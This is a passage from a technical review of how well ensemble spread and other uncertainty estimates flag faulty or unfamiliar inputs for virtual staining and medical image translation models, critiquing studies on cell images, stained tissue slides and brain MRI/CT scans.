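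| Drug treatment | 48 hours of enzalutamide | 96 | Part of the drop in lipid signal missing |
| Higher cell density | Growth from 20% coverage to 50%, 80% and 100% | 181, 275 and 180 | Error rising with density |

Mean uncertainty rose significantly for the three software edits and for the wrong cell type (p < 0.0001 in each case). The uncertainty maps also highlighted the overexposed corner in unevenly lit images, and pixels covered by a crystal had much higher uncertainty than their surroundings. Imboden and colleagues note that a trained expert might spot the resulting errors but could easily overlook them, which is a good reason for an automatic warning.

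With 15 fields per group, even p = 0.0001 is compatible with missing half of the faulty images at a 5% false-alarm rate, so these results are only limited evidence that uncertainty would work as an alarm. The choice of marker also made faults easier to detect. Imboden and colleagues used CD105 because its target images were clean and the predictions accurate. On a marker that the networks predict less well, uncertainty would already be high on familiar images, and a fault would have to raise it further to be noticed.

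Editing copies of test images is useful because the cells stay the same and only the fault changes. But two of the edits are easy to detect without an ensemble. A program that counts saturated pixels would catch many overexposed images, and the microscope's settings usually record the magnification. Imboden and colleagues compared the ensemble with other uncertainty methods but not with such simple checks. The wrong cell type is the more interesting case because brightness and microscope settings would not necessarily reveal it.

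Crystals are also a more realistic test than the edits. The study's methods section lists impurities among the image manipulations, but elsewhere Imboden and colleagues describe finding them by inspecting the phase-contrast images, so the crystals seem to be real. With 488 fields, this was by far the largest of the CD105 tests. Imboden and colleagues could have used it to measure how many contaminated fields can be detected from the average uncertainty, since a small crystal may barely affect that average.

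### Drug treatment and cell density

Gradual changes in living cells are harder to notice than a crystal, and drug research often studies these changes. Enzalutamide blocks the receptor for male sex hormones and reduces the fat droplets in prostate cancer cells. Imboden and colleagues trained networks on 413 images of untreated cells and tested them on 92 untreated and 96 treated fields. The networks did not fully reproduce the drop in lipid signal, so someone relying on the virtual stain would have underestimated the drug's effect. Both error and uncertainty were higher for the treated cells.

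The difference was statistically significant, but with groups this large, a gap of half a standard deviation is enough to reach p = 0.001, the weaker of the two levels that Imboden and colleagues mark in these charts. If the scores are normally distributed, a gap of that size gives an AUROC of only about 0.63, and a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch about 12% of the treated fields. The real gap may be considerably larger, but the p-value doesn't establish that.

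In the density test, networks trained on the sparsest cultures showed steadily higher uncertainty as coverage increased, and the error rose too. Imboden and colleagues attribute this to changes in the cells' shape and density. However, the scores are averages over the whole field, and a sparse field is mostly bare dish, where the networks' predictions differ little. If the uncertainty were always 10 on a cell and 1 on bare dish, the field average would rise from 2.8 at 20% coverage to 10 at full coverage, even though no cell had become harder to translate. The average error could rise for the same reason.

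Averaging over cell pixels only, much as Siddiqui and colleagues average over tissue, would remove this effect. Another useful control would be a second ensemble trained on dense cultures. If the density of the training cultures matters, its uncertainty on dense fields should be lower than that of the ensemble trained on sparse cultures. This objection applies less to the drug test because enzalutamide slows cell growth, so the treated fields should, if anything, contain fewer cells.

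### Did the calibration use the answers?

Imboden and colleagues write that they repeated the calibration for "all molecular markers and imaging conditions throughout all experiments". It isn't clear whether "imaging conditions" includes the artificially altered ones. It could, because an edited phase-contrast image still has its original fluorescence image as a target, and the drug and density tests also had real stains.

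If the curve was refit on the shifted images, the rise in mean uncertainty could come partly from the measured errors rather than the spread. Refitting would also partly explain the close agreement between the uncertainty and error charts for drug treatment and cell density.

Refitting would not affect the evidence about location, because it does not change how the pixels within an image rank. The study therefore gives firmer support for using the map to find a fault within an image than for using the average to decide which images are faulty. The code and images are public, so other researchers could check the evidence on averages by repeating the comparisons with the raw standard deviation.

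### Comparing seven ways to estimate uncertainty

Imboden and colleagues also compared seven methods by how well each method's most uncertain pixels matched the boxes drawn around unfamiliar content. In one set of images, the boxes contained prostate cancer cells cut from other images and pasted among stromal cells, and in the other, impurities.

FastEnsemble did about as well as the ordinary ensemble of six independently trained networks, followed by Snapshot and BatchEnsemble. Monte Carlo dropout, SVI and SGLD did worse. Extra training does not explain the ensembles' lead, because FastEnsemble, Snapshot and BatchEnsemble trained for roughly as many epochs as the weaker methods. Only the ordinary ensemble took about five times as long.

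Imboden and colleagues suspect that the three weaker methods approximate a Bayesian network too coarsely. The settings may also have contributed to the weak results. During sampling, SGLD ran with a learning rate 1,000 times smaller than in training. In the standard version of SGLD, this also makes the random noise about 32 times smaller, so the saved networks probably differed very little. The dropout rate was 0.5, far above the 0.001 that Ebert and colleagues used on fluid flows. At such a high rate, familiar pixels also get a large variance, so unfamiliar ones may not stand out. The comparison is good evidence against these versions of the methods, but a tuned dropout rate or a longer SGLD run might do better.

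The boxes also include some ordinary background around each cell, which lowers the measured AUROC. If a quarter of the pixels in the boxes are background that scores like the rest of the image, even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only 0.875. This affects all the methods in a similar way, so their ranking is easier to trust than the absolute values. Pasted cells can also have cut edges that no real culture contains, and a method might respond to the edge instead of the cell.

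This result is consistent with Baltruschat and colleagues' finding that an ensemble's uncertainty tracked errors on brain scans better than dropout's did. In Ou and colleagues' stent test, however, repeated sampling from a single diffusion model did as well as an ensemble. Repeated sampling was not possible here because the U-Nets return one fixed output per image.

### High spread on familiar cells

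Uncertainty can also be high when nothing about the input is unusual. In *Evaluating virtual staining for high-throughput screening*, Tonks, Hsu and colleagues (2023) used images from drug screens at the pharmaceutical company GSK to train pix2pixHD, a high-resolution successor to pix2pix. The model predicted stains for nuclei, cytoplasm and DNA damage from bright-field images, which are taken with ordinary transmitted light. To see where the model was unsure, they ran it 400 times on the same input with dropout on and mapped the standard deviation of the outputs.

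The variation was highest at the spots that mark DNA damage and in the brightest parts of the cytoplasm. The predicted spots looked plausible but were in the wrong places. Tonks and colleagues believe that the bright-field image doesn't contain the information needed to place them. If so, the uncertainty is aleatoric and would appear for every ordinary cell with damaged DNA. A user who treated high variation as a sign of unfamiliar input would keep flagging normal images. At the least, the threshold for flagging an image would have to be set separately for each stain.

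A prediction can still be useful when the spots' positions are highly uncertain. For some cell types, the predicted number of spots was still fairly accurate, since a count does not depend on where the spots are. A laboratory that needs only the count might reject good predictions if it relies on a pixel-level uncertainty map.

Conversely, pixel-level error can make a poor prediction look accurate. In tests by Tonks and colleagues, the virtual DNA-damage stain had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 34.9 decibels, close to the 35.2 for nuclei and 35.1 for cytoplasm. But when they extracted 50 measurements of the kind used in drug screening, replacing the real stain with the virtual one raised the average error from 0.27 to 0.63 standard deviations. Large areas of empty background had inflated the pixel scores. Imboden and colleagues also judged their uncertainty by pixel-level measures, so the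 correlations they report may not hold for measurements that biologists take from the images.

Tonks (2025), in *Quantifying the uncertainty and generalisability of machine learning-based virtual staining*, goes further by having models predict a distribution of possible values for each cell's features. These predictions are hard to check because the real stain gives only one value per cell. The usual solution is a proper scoring rule, which compares a predicted distribution with a single observed value so that the true distribution scores best on average. *A Proper Scoring Rule for Virtual Staining* (2026) applies one to this problem.

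### Real changes of cell type and drug dose

Tonks, Hood and colleagues (2024), in *Can virtual staining for high-throughput screening generalize?*, measured how accuracy changes under real shifts, using 772,416 images of lung, ovarian and breast cells. They labeled wells as toxic if the cells had received one of the three highest doses of a test compound or a drug known to kill cells. Wells with the three lowest doses or only the solvent counted as non-toxic. They then used networks trained on one cell type and condition to translate images of another.

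New conditions did surprisingly little harm to the networks' predictions. For all three stains and all three cell types, networks trained only on non-toxic wells gave better results on toxic wells than networks trained on toxic wells did, as measured by signal-to-noise ratio and by how well the outlines of cells and nuclei matched the real ones. Tonks and colleagues suggest that healthy cultures contain a wider variety of cells, including some with natural DNA damage, while toxic doses push cells into a few similar states. One exception was the cytoplasm of lung cells, for which the biological measurements got worse even though the pixel and outline scores improved.

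This result affects how to interpret the enzalutamide test. Imboden and colleagues compared the same networks' errors on treated and untreated cells, whereas Tonks and colleagues compared different networks on the same treated cells. Only the second design can separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of treated cells possibly being harder for any model to translate. Imboden and colleagues could have separated the two by also training an ensemble on enzalutamide-treated cells.

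Changing the cell type had less predictable effects. Networks trained on ovarian cells did well on lung cells by pixel and outline measures, in some cases slightly better than networks trained on lung cells, but their biological measurements were clearly worse. They did poorly on most measures for breast cells. Networks trained on breast cells did poorly on both other types and missed many nuclei. In a sample of images, breast cultures had less than half as many cells per image as ovarian ones and a third as many as lung ones. Tonks and colleagues think this sparseness explains the poor results, which lends some support to the idea that density is a real shift and not just an artifact of averaging. They also mention the simpler explanation that fewer cells per image means less training data.

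Tonks and colleagues measured error, not uncertainty, but their study already contains most of what a better test of ensemble spread would need. They trained every network three times from different random starts, 54 runs in all, and averaged the accuracy of the three versions. Those versions could also serve as a small ensemble, whose spread could be compared with the true error on test sets of 3,510 to 6,856 images, with real changes of cell type and dose instead of software edits. Three members give a noisy estimate of the spread at each pixel, but with so many images this would still be a much stronger test than 15 fields per shift.

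### Using spread to adapt to a new microscope

Ensemble spread can also help decide how to adapt a network to unfamiliar images. In *Uncertainty-Guided Selective Adaptation Enables Cross-Platform Predictive Fluorescence Microscopy* (2026), Yang, Bai and colleagues, from the same laboratory as the 2023 study, use it to choose how many layers of a U-Net to retrain for a new microscope. Without adaptation, when a network that predicted nuclei from phase-contrast images received bright-field images instead, the correlation between its predictions and the true stain fell from about 0.98 to about 0.16.

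Yang and colleagues start from adversarial discriminative domain adaptation (ADDA), which copies the trained network and retrains the copy on unlabeled images from the new microscope. A discriminator is trained to distinguish the original network's features for old images from the copy's features for new ones, while the copy is trained to make them indistinguishable. ADDA raised the correlation for nuclei to 0.91, but retraining the whole network can also damage what it has learned about cells. They therefore retrain only the first few layers, which respond to contrast and texture, and freeze the rest. For CD29, a surface marker that is harder to predict than nuclei, the correlation was 0.73 without adaptation, 0.77 with full ADDA and 0.85 with only three retrained layers.

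The best number of layers varied. One layer was often enough for simulated changes in exposure or lighting, but the most severe ones needed two. A laboratory without true stains can't find the best depth by measuring accuracy, so Yang and colleagues train five networks at each depth $k$ and choose the depth with the lowest average spread on the $N$ new images:

$$\hat k=\arg\min_k\;\frac{1}{N\,|\Omega|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{p\in\Omega}\operatorname{SD}_{m=1,\dots,5}\Big(f^{(k)}_m(x_i)_p\Big)$$

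Here $\Omega$ is the set of pixels and $f^{(k)}_m$ is the $m$-th network with its first $k$ layers retrained. In tests with known targets, accuracy was higher when the spread was lower, both for the switch from phase contrast to bright field and for simulated changes in exposure, lighting and magnification.

This is an easier task than raising an alarm because the candidates all translate the same images. Differences in cell density or stain brightness largely cancel out, and no threshold is needed. The published comparisons are between adapted networks, so they don't show whether the spread of the unadapted ones would have revealed that the correlation had fallen to 0.16.

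Choosing the lowest spread can select a bad adaptation, since five networks that all return a blank image have no spread. It might also favor shallow adaptation whether or not it is more accurate, because retraining fewer layers gives the five networks less opportunity to drift apart. The clearest contrast in the study doesn't separate this bias from accuracy, because retraining three layers is more accurate than retraining fifteen and is also what the bias would favor. A stronger test would be whether the spread correctly favors two layers over one in the cases of severe overexposure. The search also takes a lot of computation, since sixteen depths with five networks each require 80 adaptation runs for every learning rate tried.

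It is also unclear whether the procedure needs stained samples from the new domain. Yang and colleagues saved the version of each network whose output correlated best with real stains on validation images, but they don't specify whether those images came from the old or the new domain.

The two studies from this laboratory got different results with magnification. In the earlier one, the wrong magnification made CD105 predictions patchy and raised the uncertainty. In the later one, the unadapted CD29 network still worked fairly well on images enlarged by up to 1.6 times, and full ADDA made its predictions worse. These results are compatible, since the studies used different markers and perhaps different degrees of enlargement. But they show that the type of fault alone is a poor guide to how unfamiliar it is to a particular network.

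After the simulated faults, Yang and colleagues tested mouse kidney images from four other microscopes, including a teaching microscope with an iPhone 4 at the eyepiece and a 3D-printed one in two configurations. Three of the four setups cannot take fluorescence images, so there was no true stain for a pixel-by-pixel comparison. Nine microscopists rated images without knowing their origin and preferred the adapted ones. Software located nuclei in the adapted images with nearly 90% accuracy on ten hand-labeled fields per microscope. For the 3D-printed microscope in its basic configuration, adaptation made the nuclei clearer but not the hollow centers of the kidney tubules.

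## Tests on tissue slides: staining differences and slide artifacts

A laboratory makes a tissue slide by cutting the tissue, staining it and sealing it under glass. A scanner then photographs the slide. Each of these steps can make the image look different from a virtual staining model's training data.

### How staining, scanners and artifacts change a slide

Dyes absorb light, so Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, describe each pixel by its optical density, which increases with the amount of dye. If a pixel has brightness $I$ and clear glass has brightness $I_0$, then

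$$-\log\frac{I}{I_0}\;\approx\; i_H s_H+i_E s_E+i_R s_R$$

Here $s_H$ and $s_E$ are the colors of hematoxylin and eosin, $i_H$ and $i_E$ are the amounts of each, and the last term covers whatever the two dyes don't explain. If a laboratory's stain deposits 50% more dye, a pixel that let through 50% of the light now lets through 35%, while one that let through 90% still lets through 85%. Because the darkening is uneven, a simple brightness correction can't undo it. In a large collection of matched slide images, Schoenpflug and colleagues found that the staining protocol mainly affected the intensity of hematoxylin, while the scanner had more effect on color and on the intensity of eosin.

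Sirius Red staining varies far more than H&E staining. Wojciechowska, Malacrino and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement*, examined 686 Sirius Red liver biopsies from four patient cohorts and more than 20 clinical sites. Some laboratories had used Sirius Red alone, and others had added one or two dyes. In one cohort, some collagen looked black because a green dye had also bound to it. In another, the cell nuclei had turned red along with the collagen. Dyes also fade with age, and the oldest slides dated from 1998. H&E slides from the same cohorts differed only slightly in hue. For a model that predicts Sirius Red from H&E, the input stain is therefore more uniform than the target stain, and the output imitates whichever version of Sirius Red was on the training slides.

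Scanners differ in color and slightly in scale. At the same nominal magnification, pixel width in these cohorts ranged from 0.453 to 0.500 micrometers. A 512-pixel tile at the largest pixel width covers 22% more tissue than one at the smallest, and its cells look about 9% smaller. *SCORPION* (2025) provides H&E images of the same tissue from several scanners, so researchers can measure the scanner's effect without interference from tissue differences.

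Folds, bubbles and pen marks affect only part of a slide. At a fold, light passes through two layers of tissue, so the optical density roughly doubles, and a pixel that would let through 50% of the light with one layer lets through about 25%. An air bubble distorts the image at its edge. Pen ink hides the tissue and adds a color that no stain produces. *SliDL*, which presents a toolbox for slide images, warns that pathologists often mark tumors with pen, so a classifier may learn to recognize the ink instead of the cancer.

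*GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection* reports at least one artifact on 97.1% of slides, but the median affected area was only 1.46% of the tissue, too little to show up in an average over the whole slide.

A new stain affects some models more than others. Schoenpflug and colleagues recolored slides from 738 patients with colorectal cancer to imitate four staining conditions, then ran 306 classifiers that predict a genetic feature of the tumor. Across the conditions, AUROC varied by 0.007 for the most stable classifier and by 0.079 for the least stable. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that even the best sarcoma models lost 6% to 10% of their accuracy on slides stained at several institutions. Adding a few such slides to the training data recovered much of the loss.

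### Ensemble spread in six virtual staining models

Siddiqui and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten models for each of six designs that translate H&E-stained images into Sirius Red. The designs are CycleGAN, MUNIT, CycleDiffusion, UNIT, DCLGAN and UVCGAN. UNIT encodes both stains in a shared representation. DCLGAN adds a loss that ties each patch of the output to the matching patch of the input. UVCGAN's generator has a transformer in the middle and is first trained to fill in masked parts of images.

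They computed the spread on 9,365 tiles from five mice kept out of training and compared it with the round-trip error in restoring each H&E tile. The table's first two columns give the tile scores on the study's brightness scale. The next two give the correlation between spread and error across tiles, and the last gives the average rank correlation between pixels within a tile.

| Design | Median spread | Interquartile range | Pearson, across tiles | Rank, across tiles | Rank, within a tile |
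|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 39.1 | 3.4 | 0.51 | −0.18 | 0.15 |
| UNIT | 37.7–41.4 | 3.3–3.8 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| MUNIT | 41.4 | 3.3–3.8 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| DCLGAN | 39.3 | 1.5 | 0.66 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| UVCGAN | 37.7 | 3.3–3.8 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| CycleDiffusion | 23.4 | 5.9 | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.06 |

Each GAN ensemble's spread is nearly the same on most tiles, possibly because its members differ in their overall shade of red, which would add a similar amount to every tile. The interquartile range of the spread is 9% of the median for CycleGAN and 4% for DCLGAN, compared with 25% for CycleDiffusion. Subtracting each member's average color before computing the variance would show how much of the spread concerns the tissue itself.

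Choosing the design whose ensemble agreed most would have meant choosing the one that measured collagen least accurately. CycleDiffusion had the lowest median spread but the largest error in the share of tissue occupied by collagen, 5.1 percentage points against 0.8 to 4.3 for the GANs. These errors come from single models, and Siddiqui and colleagues used the same five mice to choose the best size of each design, so the lowest errors are probably too optimistic.

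For the GANs, the Pearson correlations between spread and error range from 0.50 to 0.66, but the rank correlations range from −0.18 to 0.21. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute the gap to a small number of extreme tiles. For example, suppose that spread and error are unrelated in 99% of the tiles, and that the other 94 tiles lie ten standard deviations above the rest on both. The Pearson correlation is then about 0.50, but the rank correlation is only 0.03.

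If the tiles with extreme spread also have the largest errors, flagging them would still be worthwhile, even though the spread doesn't help to rank the others. But some of the extreme values could come from almost empty tiles at the edge of the tissue, because Siddiqui and colleagues kept every tile with at least 0.1% tissue, which can mean as few as 66 tissue pixels.

Within a tile, spread and error agreed too weakly to be useful for any design. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that pixel-level uncertainty is not a reliable quality check. Imboden and colleagues had more success locating crystals and foreign cells, but a foreign object is a much more obvious fault than a slightly worse translation of ordinary liver.

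Siddiqui and colleagues also calculated a calibration error. They rescaled spread and round-trip error to run from 0 to 1, sorted the tiles into ten bins by spread, and averaged the gap between the two across the bins. DCLGAN had the smallest gap (0.055) and CycleDiffusion the largest (0.214). But the gap can be small even when spread is uninformative. If the rescaled spread were 0.3 on every tile and the errors also averaged 0.3, the gap would be zero. DCLGAN's rank correlation was about zero, which suggests that its gap is small partly for this reason. In all six designs, the tiles with the lowest spread had more error than their spread implied.

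### The limits of round-trip error

The round-trip error is an imperfect proxy for translation error because it misses any mistake that the return generator undoes. It is also measured in H&E colors, while the spread is measured in Sirius Red colors.

The proxy is especially doubtful for CycleDiffusion. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute its correlation of −0.03 to its large, nearly constant round-trip error, which is between 30.0 and 38.6 for 98% of tiles. However, the range for four of the GANs is 0.7 to 6.7, which is narrower in absolute terms, so a lack of variation can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps most of CycleDiffusion's round-trip error comes from inaccuracies in encoding a tile into noise and decoding it again, which may have little to do with where the model puts collagen. In that case, the correlation is weak evidence about whether the spread is useful.

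The study also has no shifted test set. The test mice came from the same experiment and staining laboratory as the 30 training mice, and Siddiqui and colleagues had excluded slides on which folds, bubbles or scanning failures affected most of the section. Their results are therefore evidence about calibration on familiar tissue, not about OOD detection. Researchers could run a modest OOD test with the same data by training a new ensemble without the five training mice that had the most advanced scarring, 63 days after surgery, and checking whether its spread rises on them.

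### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested a virtual staining ensemble on slides from a different staining laboratory. *UNIStainNet* describes robustness across sites as largely unexplored in virtual staining generally. Other researchers have corrupted the inputs of virtual staining models or, like Oh and colleagues, built hallucination detectors, but neither kind of work measures how ensemble spread responds to a new stain.

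It is hard to predict how a stronger stain will affect the spread. CycleGAN's generator uses instance normalization, which shifts and rescales each internal feature map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each image. This partly cancels any change that affects the whole tile evenly. It may help the model translate tiles with a stronger stain, but it could also keep the spread from rising when the stain does cause errors.

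A first test could use existing slides, since Siddiqui and colleagues have released their models and data. The recoloring method of Schoenpflug and colleagues changes the stain while preserving the tissue structure. Running the ensembles on recolored H&E tiles would show whether the spread rises. Since the collagen stays the same, the change in predicted collagen would also give a rough measure of the harm from the stain change.

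### Collagen segmentation across four cohorts

Wojciechowska and colleagues used an ensemble to estimate uncertainty on biopsies they had collected, which contain real staining differences. However, their model segments the collagen in real Sirius Red images instead of translating images.

The uncertainty tests used far fewer than 686 slides. One annotator marked collagen on 38 slides from three cohorts, CALM, PREV and UK-AIH. UK-AIH was the most varied, with slides from 20 British hospitals. The fourth cohort, HepaT1ca, had five annotated slides and was not used for training. There were 1,970 training tiles and 397 validation tiles, 151 of them from HepaT1ca.

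Wojciechowska and colleagues trained ensembles of ten U-Nets. If member $m$ assigns a pixel the probability $p_m$ of being collagen, and $\hat p$ is the average over the $M$ members, the uncertainty at that pixel is

$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\hat p)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If five members give a pixel a 0.9 probability of being collagen and five give it 0.1, the aleatoric part is 0.09 and the epistemic part is 0.16. The epistemic part can't exceed 0.25, its value when half the members give a probability of 1 and half give 0.

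The epistemic uncertainty, averaged over a tile, was typically around 0.002. Wojciechowska and colleagues propose using this value as a practical criterion and reviewing predictions with markedly higher uncertainty first, because they may come from unfamiliar regions. The results below are for an ensemble trained on the first three cohorts together. The Dice score measures the overlap between predicted and annotated collagen, where 1 is a perfect match.

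| Cohort | Dice score | Mean epistemic uncertainty | Mean aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | 0.834 | 0.002 | 0.026 |
| PREV | 0.864 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| UK-AIH | 0.795 | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| HepaT1ca (unseen) | 0.555 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

Segmentation was much worse on the unseen cohort than on CALM, but the mean epistemic uncertainty was no higher. A threshold of 0.002 would not have separated the two cohorts, and it would probably have flagged many ordinary CALM tiles, since their average uncertainty is 0.002. The abstract of *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement* states that the uncertainty maps identify artifacts and out-of-distribution regions, but these averages are not evidence that the ensemble could detect a new staining style.

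This failure is hard to interpret for two reasons. The values are rounded to three decimals, so 0.001 and 0.002 could stand for values that are almost equal or that differ by a factor of nearly five. The tiles may also differ in content. Tiles with little collagen have uncertainty close to zero, and Wojciechowska and colleagues removed tiles with less than 5% collagen from the three training cohorts but report that they kept all tiles from HepaT1ca. If many of those contained little collagen, their average uncertainty would be low for a reason unrelated to staining. Comparing tiles with similar amounts of collagen would show whether this explains the result.

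The evidence on artifacts is more favorable but very limited. In one example tile, an air bubble stands out clearly in the epistemic map because some members labeled it as collagen and others did not. Such a fault could also raise the tile's average epistemic uncertainty. For example, a bubble that covered 5% of a tile, with an uncertainty of 0.16 in its pixels, would raise the average from 0.002 to about 0.010. Wojciechowska and colleagues didn't measure how many bubbles or folds the criterion catches, or how many clean tiles it flags.

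They write that quantifying the correlation between uncertainty and accuracy would require ground-truth scoring across all cohorts. But they could have made a first estimate from the 397 validation tiles, which already had annotations.

The result may not apply to virtual staining. A segmentation network's probabilities can saturate, so if all ten ensemble members return a value near 0 for an unfamiliar shade of collagen, their variance is almost zero. A translation network outputs a color, which leaves more room for visible disagreement. In this test, the unfamiliar staining was also in the Sirius Red input, whereas a virtual staining model would receive a new version of H&E, which is usually a milder change.

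### Evidence from tissue classifiers

Most tests of uncertainty under a change of hospital, scanner or tissue use networks that classify tiles, often as tumor or normal, rather than translate images. These studies usually calculate uncertainty from averaged class probabilities, not from the variance of pixel values. They are useful mainly because they cover shifts that have not been tested in virtual staining.

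Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues (2020), in *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?*, trained an ensemble of five networks to find breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. They measured how well the ensemble's confidence separated correct from wrong predictions. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.839 on slides from hospitals represented in training to 0.823 on slides from a new hospital, but dropped to 0.786 on colon cancer metastases.

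The ensemble was much worse at recognizing a new type of cancer. Squamous cell carcinoma was absent from training, and the ensemble's AUROC for OOD detection on it was only 0.732. A threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar samples also flagged 92.6% of the familiar ones. A single network trained on blended pairs of images did better, with an AUROC of 0.863 and a false alarm rate of 47.5%. Thagaard and colleagues conclude that users should not expect current methods to flag novel abnormalities. Yet the ensemble classified 89.7% of the squamous set correctly, compared with 78.1% of the colon set, so its confidence was often justified.

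*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks* (Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens, 2020) reports a similar test with lymphoma as the unfamiliar tissue. A single network with several output branches, which needs only one pass per image, reached an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.868 for an ensemble and 0.865 for Monte Carlo dropout. The ensemble may have scored higher here than in the squamous test because lymphoma looks less like the training tissue. Thagaard and colleagues note that poorly differentiated squamous tumors can resemble the cancers in their training data, and their ensemble reached 0.816 on the well-differentiated ones alone.

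Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift*, separated a change of clinic from a change of scanner. Their 50 lymph node slides came from five clinics with three scanners. In one split, the unseen clinics used a scanner that was also in the training data, and in the other they used scanners that were not. Discarding the most uncertain tiles improved accuracy in both cases, and most of the gain came from discarding the first 20%. Ensembles were the most consistent, but no method was always best. Calibration was clearly worse at the unseen clinics, although accuracy was sometimes higher there than at the familiar ones. In those cases, a detector that rejected every slide from a new clinic would have discarded many good predictions.

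Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2021), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, tested uncertainty estimates on data from another medical center and on an underrepresented cancer subtype. The estimates identified 70% to 90% of the wrong predictions, and ensembles did best. That range is hard to judge without knowing how many correct predictions the same thresholds rejected.

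Ensembles have also performed worse than methods that explicitly make uncertainty depend on distance from the training data. *Uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in computational histopathology* (2022) reports that one such method outperformed both ensembles and dropout, although every method was less accurate and less well calibrated on novel samples. Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, replaced a classifier's last layer with a Gaussian process and limited how much the other layers can stretch distances between inputs. This improved OOD detection on blood cells, brain plaques and colorectal tissue, but they compared it only with dropout and an ordinary network.

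A dedicated uncertainty estimate isn't always the best signal for detecting unfamiliar slides. In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, a lung cancer classifier with a similar final layer detected them with an AUROC of 0.910 using its uncertainty estimate and 0.960 using a simpler score, one minus the average top class probability. Virtual staining models have no equivalent of this simpler score.

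## Tests on medical scans: other modalities, anomalies and missing ground truth

Hospitals often have one kind of scan but need another. Radiotherapy planning uses computed tomography (CT) to calculate how much radiation the body will absorb, although magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows soft tissue better. A model that predicts the CT scan from the MRI scan could spare the patient a second appointment. Researchers have tested the uncertainty of such models on the wrong kind of image, on lesions and implants, and on scans from other hospitals.

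### CT scans and faces in a brain MRI model

Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro tested the crudest kind of mistake, an input of the wrong type, by giving brain CT scans and photographs of faces to their CycleGAN for brain MRI. They compared an ensemble of five models against dropout, DropConnect and Flipout, which vary the predictions of a single network. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each unfamiliar set from ordinary brain MRI.

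| Method | CT, epistemic | CT, aleatoric | Faces, epistemic | Faces, aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Flipout | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DropConnect | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro's figures don't support their conclusion that epistemic uncertainty detects unfamiliar inputs for most methods and that aleatoric uncertainty does so only with Flipout. With dropout, aleatoric uncertainty did as well as epistemic uncertainty on CT scans and better on faces. Across all eight comparisons, epistemic uncertainty did better in three, worse in two and equally well in three. The ensemble's uncertainty did not distinguish faces from brain scans at all. With DropConnect, faces usually had lower uncertainty than brain scans, so an alarm would mostly have flagged the brain scans.

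The way Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro processed the scores may explain some of these results. They rescaled the uncertainty values using the minimum and maximum, but they don't specify whether all the datasets shared one range. If scores ran from 1 to 2 on MRI scans and from 10 to 20 on CT scans, rescaling each set separately would make both run from 0 to 1 and remove a perfect separation. This could explain why they report that the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty rose drastically on unfamiliar data, even though its AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.65. Flipout's epistemic values are also hard to interpret because its prior was disabled, so nothing stopped training from shrinking the noise on the weights.

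Even a perfect score on faces would not have shown that a method can detect scans from a new scanner or scans with a small lesion. A photograph of a face differs from a brain scan in color, shape and background, and a program could reject it by checking the file format. A scan from a new scanner still shows a brain, with slightly different contrast and noise, and a small lesion changes perhaps 1% of the pixels.

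### Do the two kinds of uncertainty follow their definitions?

Reinhold, He and colleagues (2020), in *Validating Uncertainty in Medical Image Translation*, tested the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty more directly. Their U-Net predicts a brain MRI scan from a CT scan. It estimates aleatoric uncertainty with a variance head and epistemic uncertainty from 50 passes with dropout.

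By definition, epistemic uncertainty should fall as training data increase. Reinhold and colleagues trained four networks on scans from 3, 5, 15 and 45 healthy people, and epistemic uncertainty on scans from five other people fell as the training set grew. Aleatoric uncertainty should rise as the input gets noisier, and it did when they added five levels of noise to the test scans.

These checks are sensible, but a score that only tracked the size of the typical error would pass both. A stricter test would also check that aleatoric uncertainty stays about the same as the training set grows, and that epistemic uncertainty doesn't just rise with the noise. The noise was added only at test time, so the noisy scans were also unfamiliar to the model. The variance head's response to them is encouraging, because training does not constrain its output on such inputs. But it also means that a rise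 in "aleatoric" uncertainty can indicate an unfamiliar input.

### Finding anomalies with a ratio

Reinhold and colleagues then placed a blank cube at random positions in the brain scans of the five test subjects, producing 25 altered scans. The cube measured 40 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) on each side, or about 28 by 28 by 40 millimeters. Epistemic uncertainty was higher inside the cube than outside. They also tested a scan of one patient with a real abnormality at the back of the brain. Both their network and an ordinary U-Net generated that region incorrectly, and the map of epistemic uncertainty highlighted it.

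However, epistemic uncertainty was also high in the skin and fat outside the skull, where nothing was wrong. Aleatoric uncertainty was high there too, which suggested a correction. In *Finding novelty with uncertainty*, Reinhold, He and colleagues (2020) divide one by the other at each voxel $p$:

$$s(p)=\frac{\text{epistemic uncertainty}(p)}{\text{aleatoric uncertainty}(p)}$$

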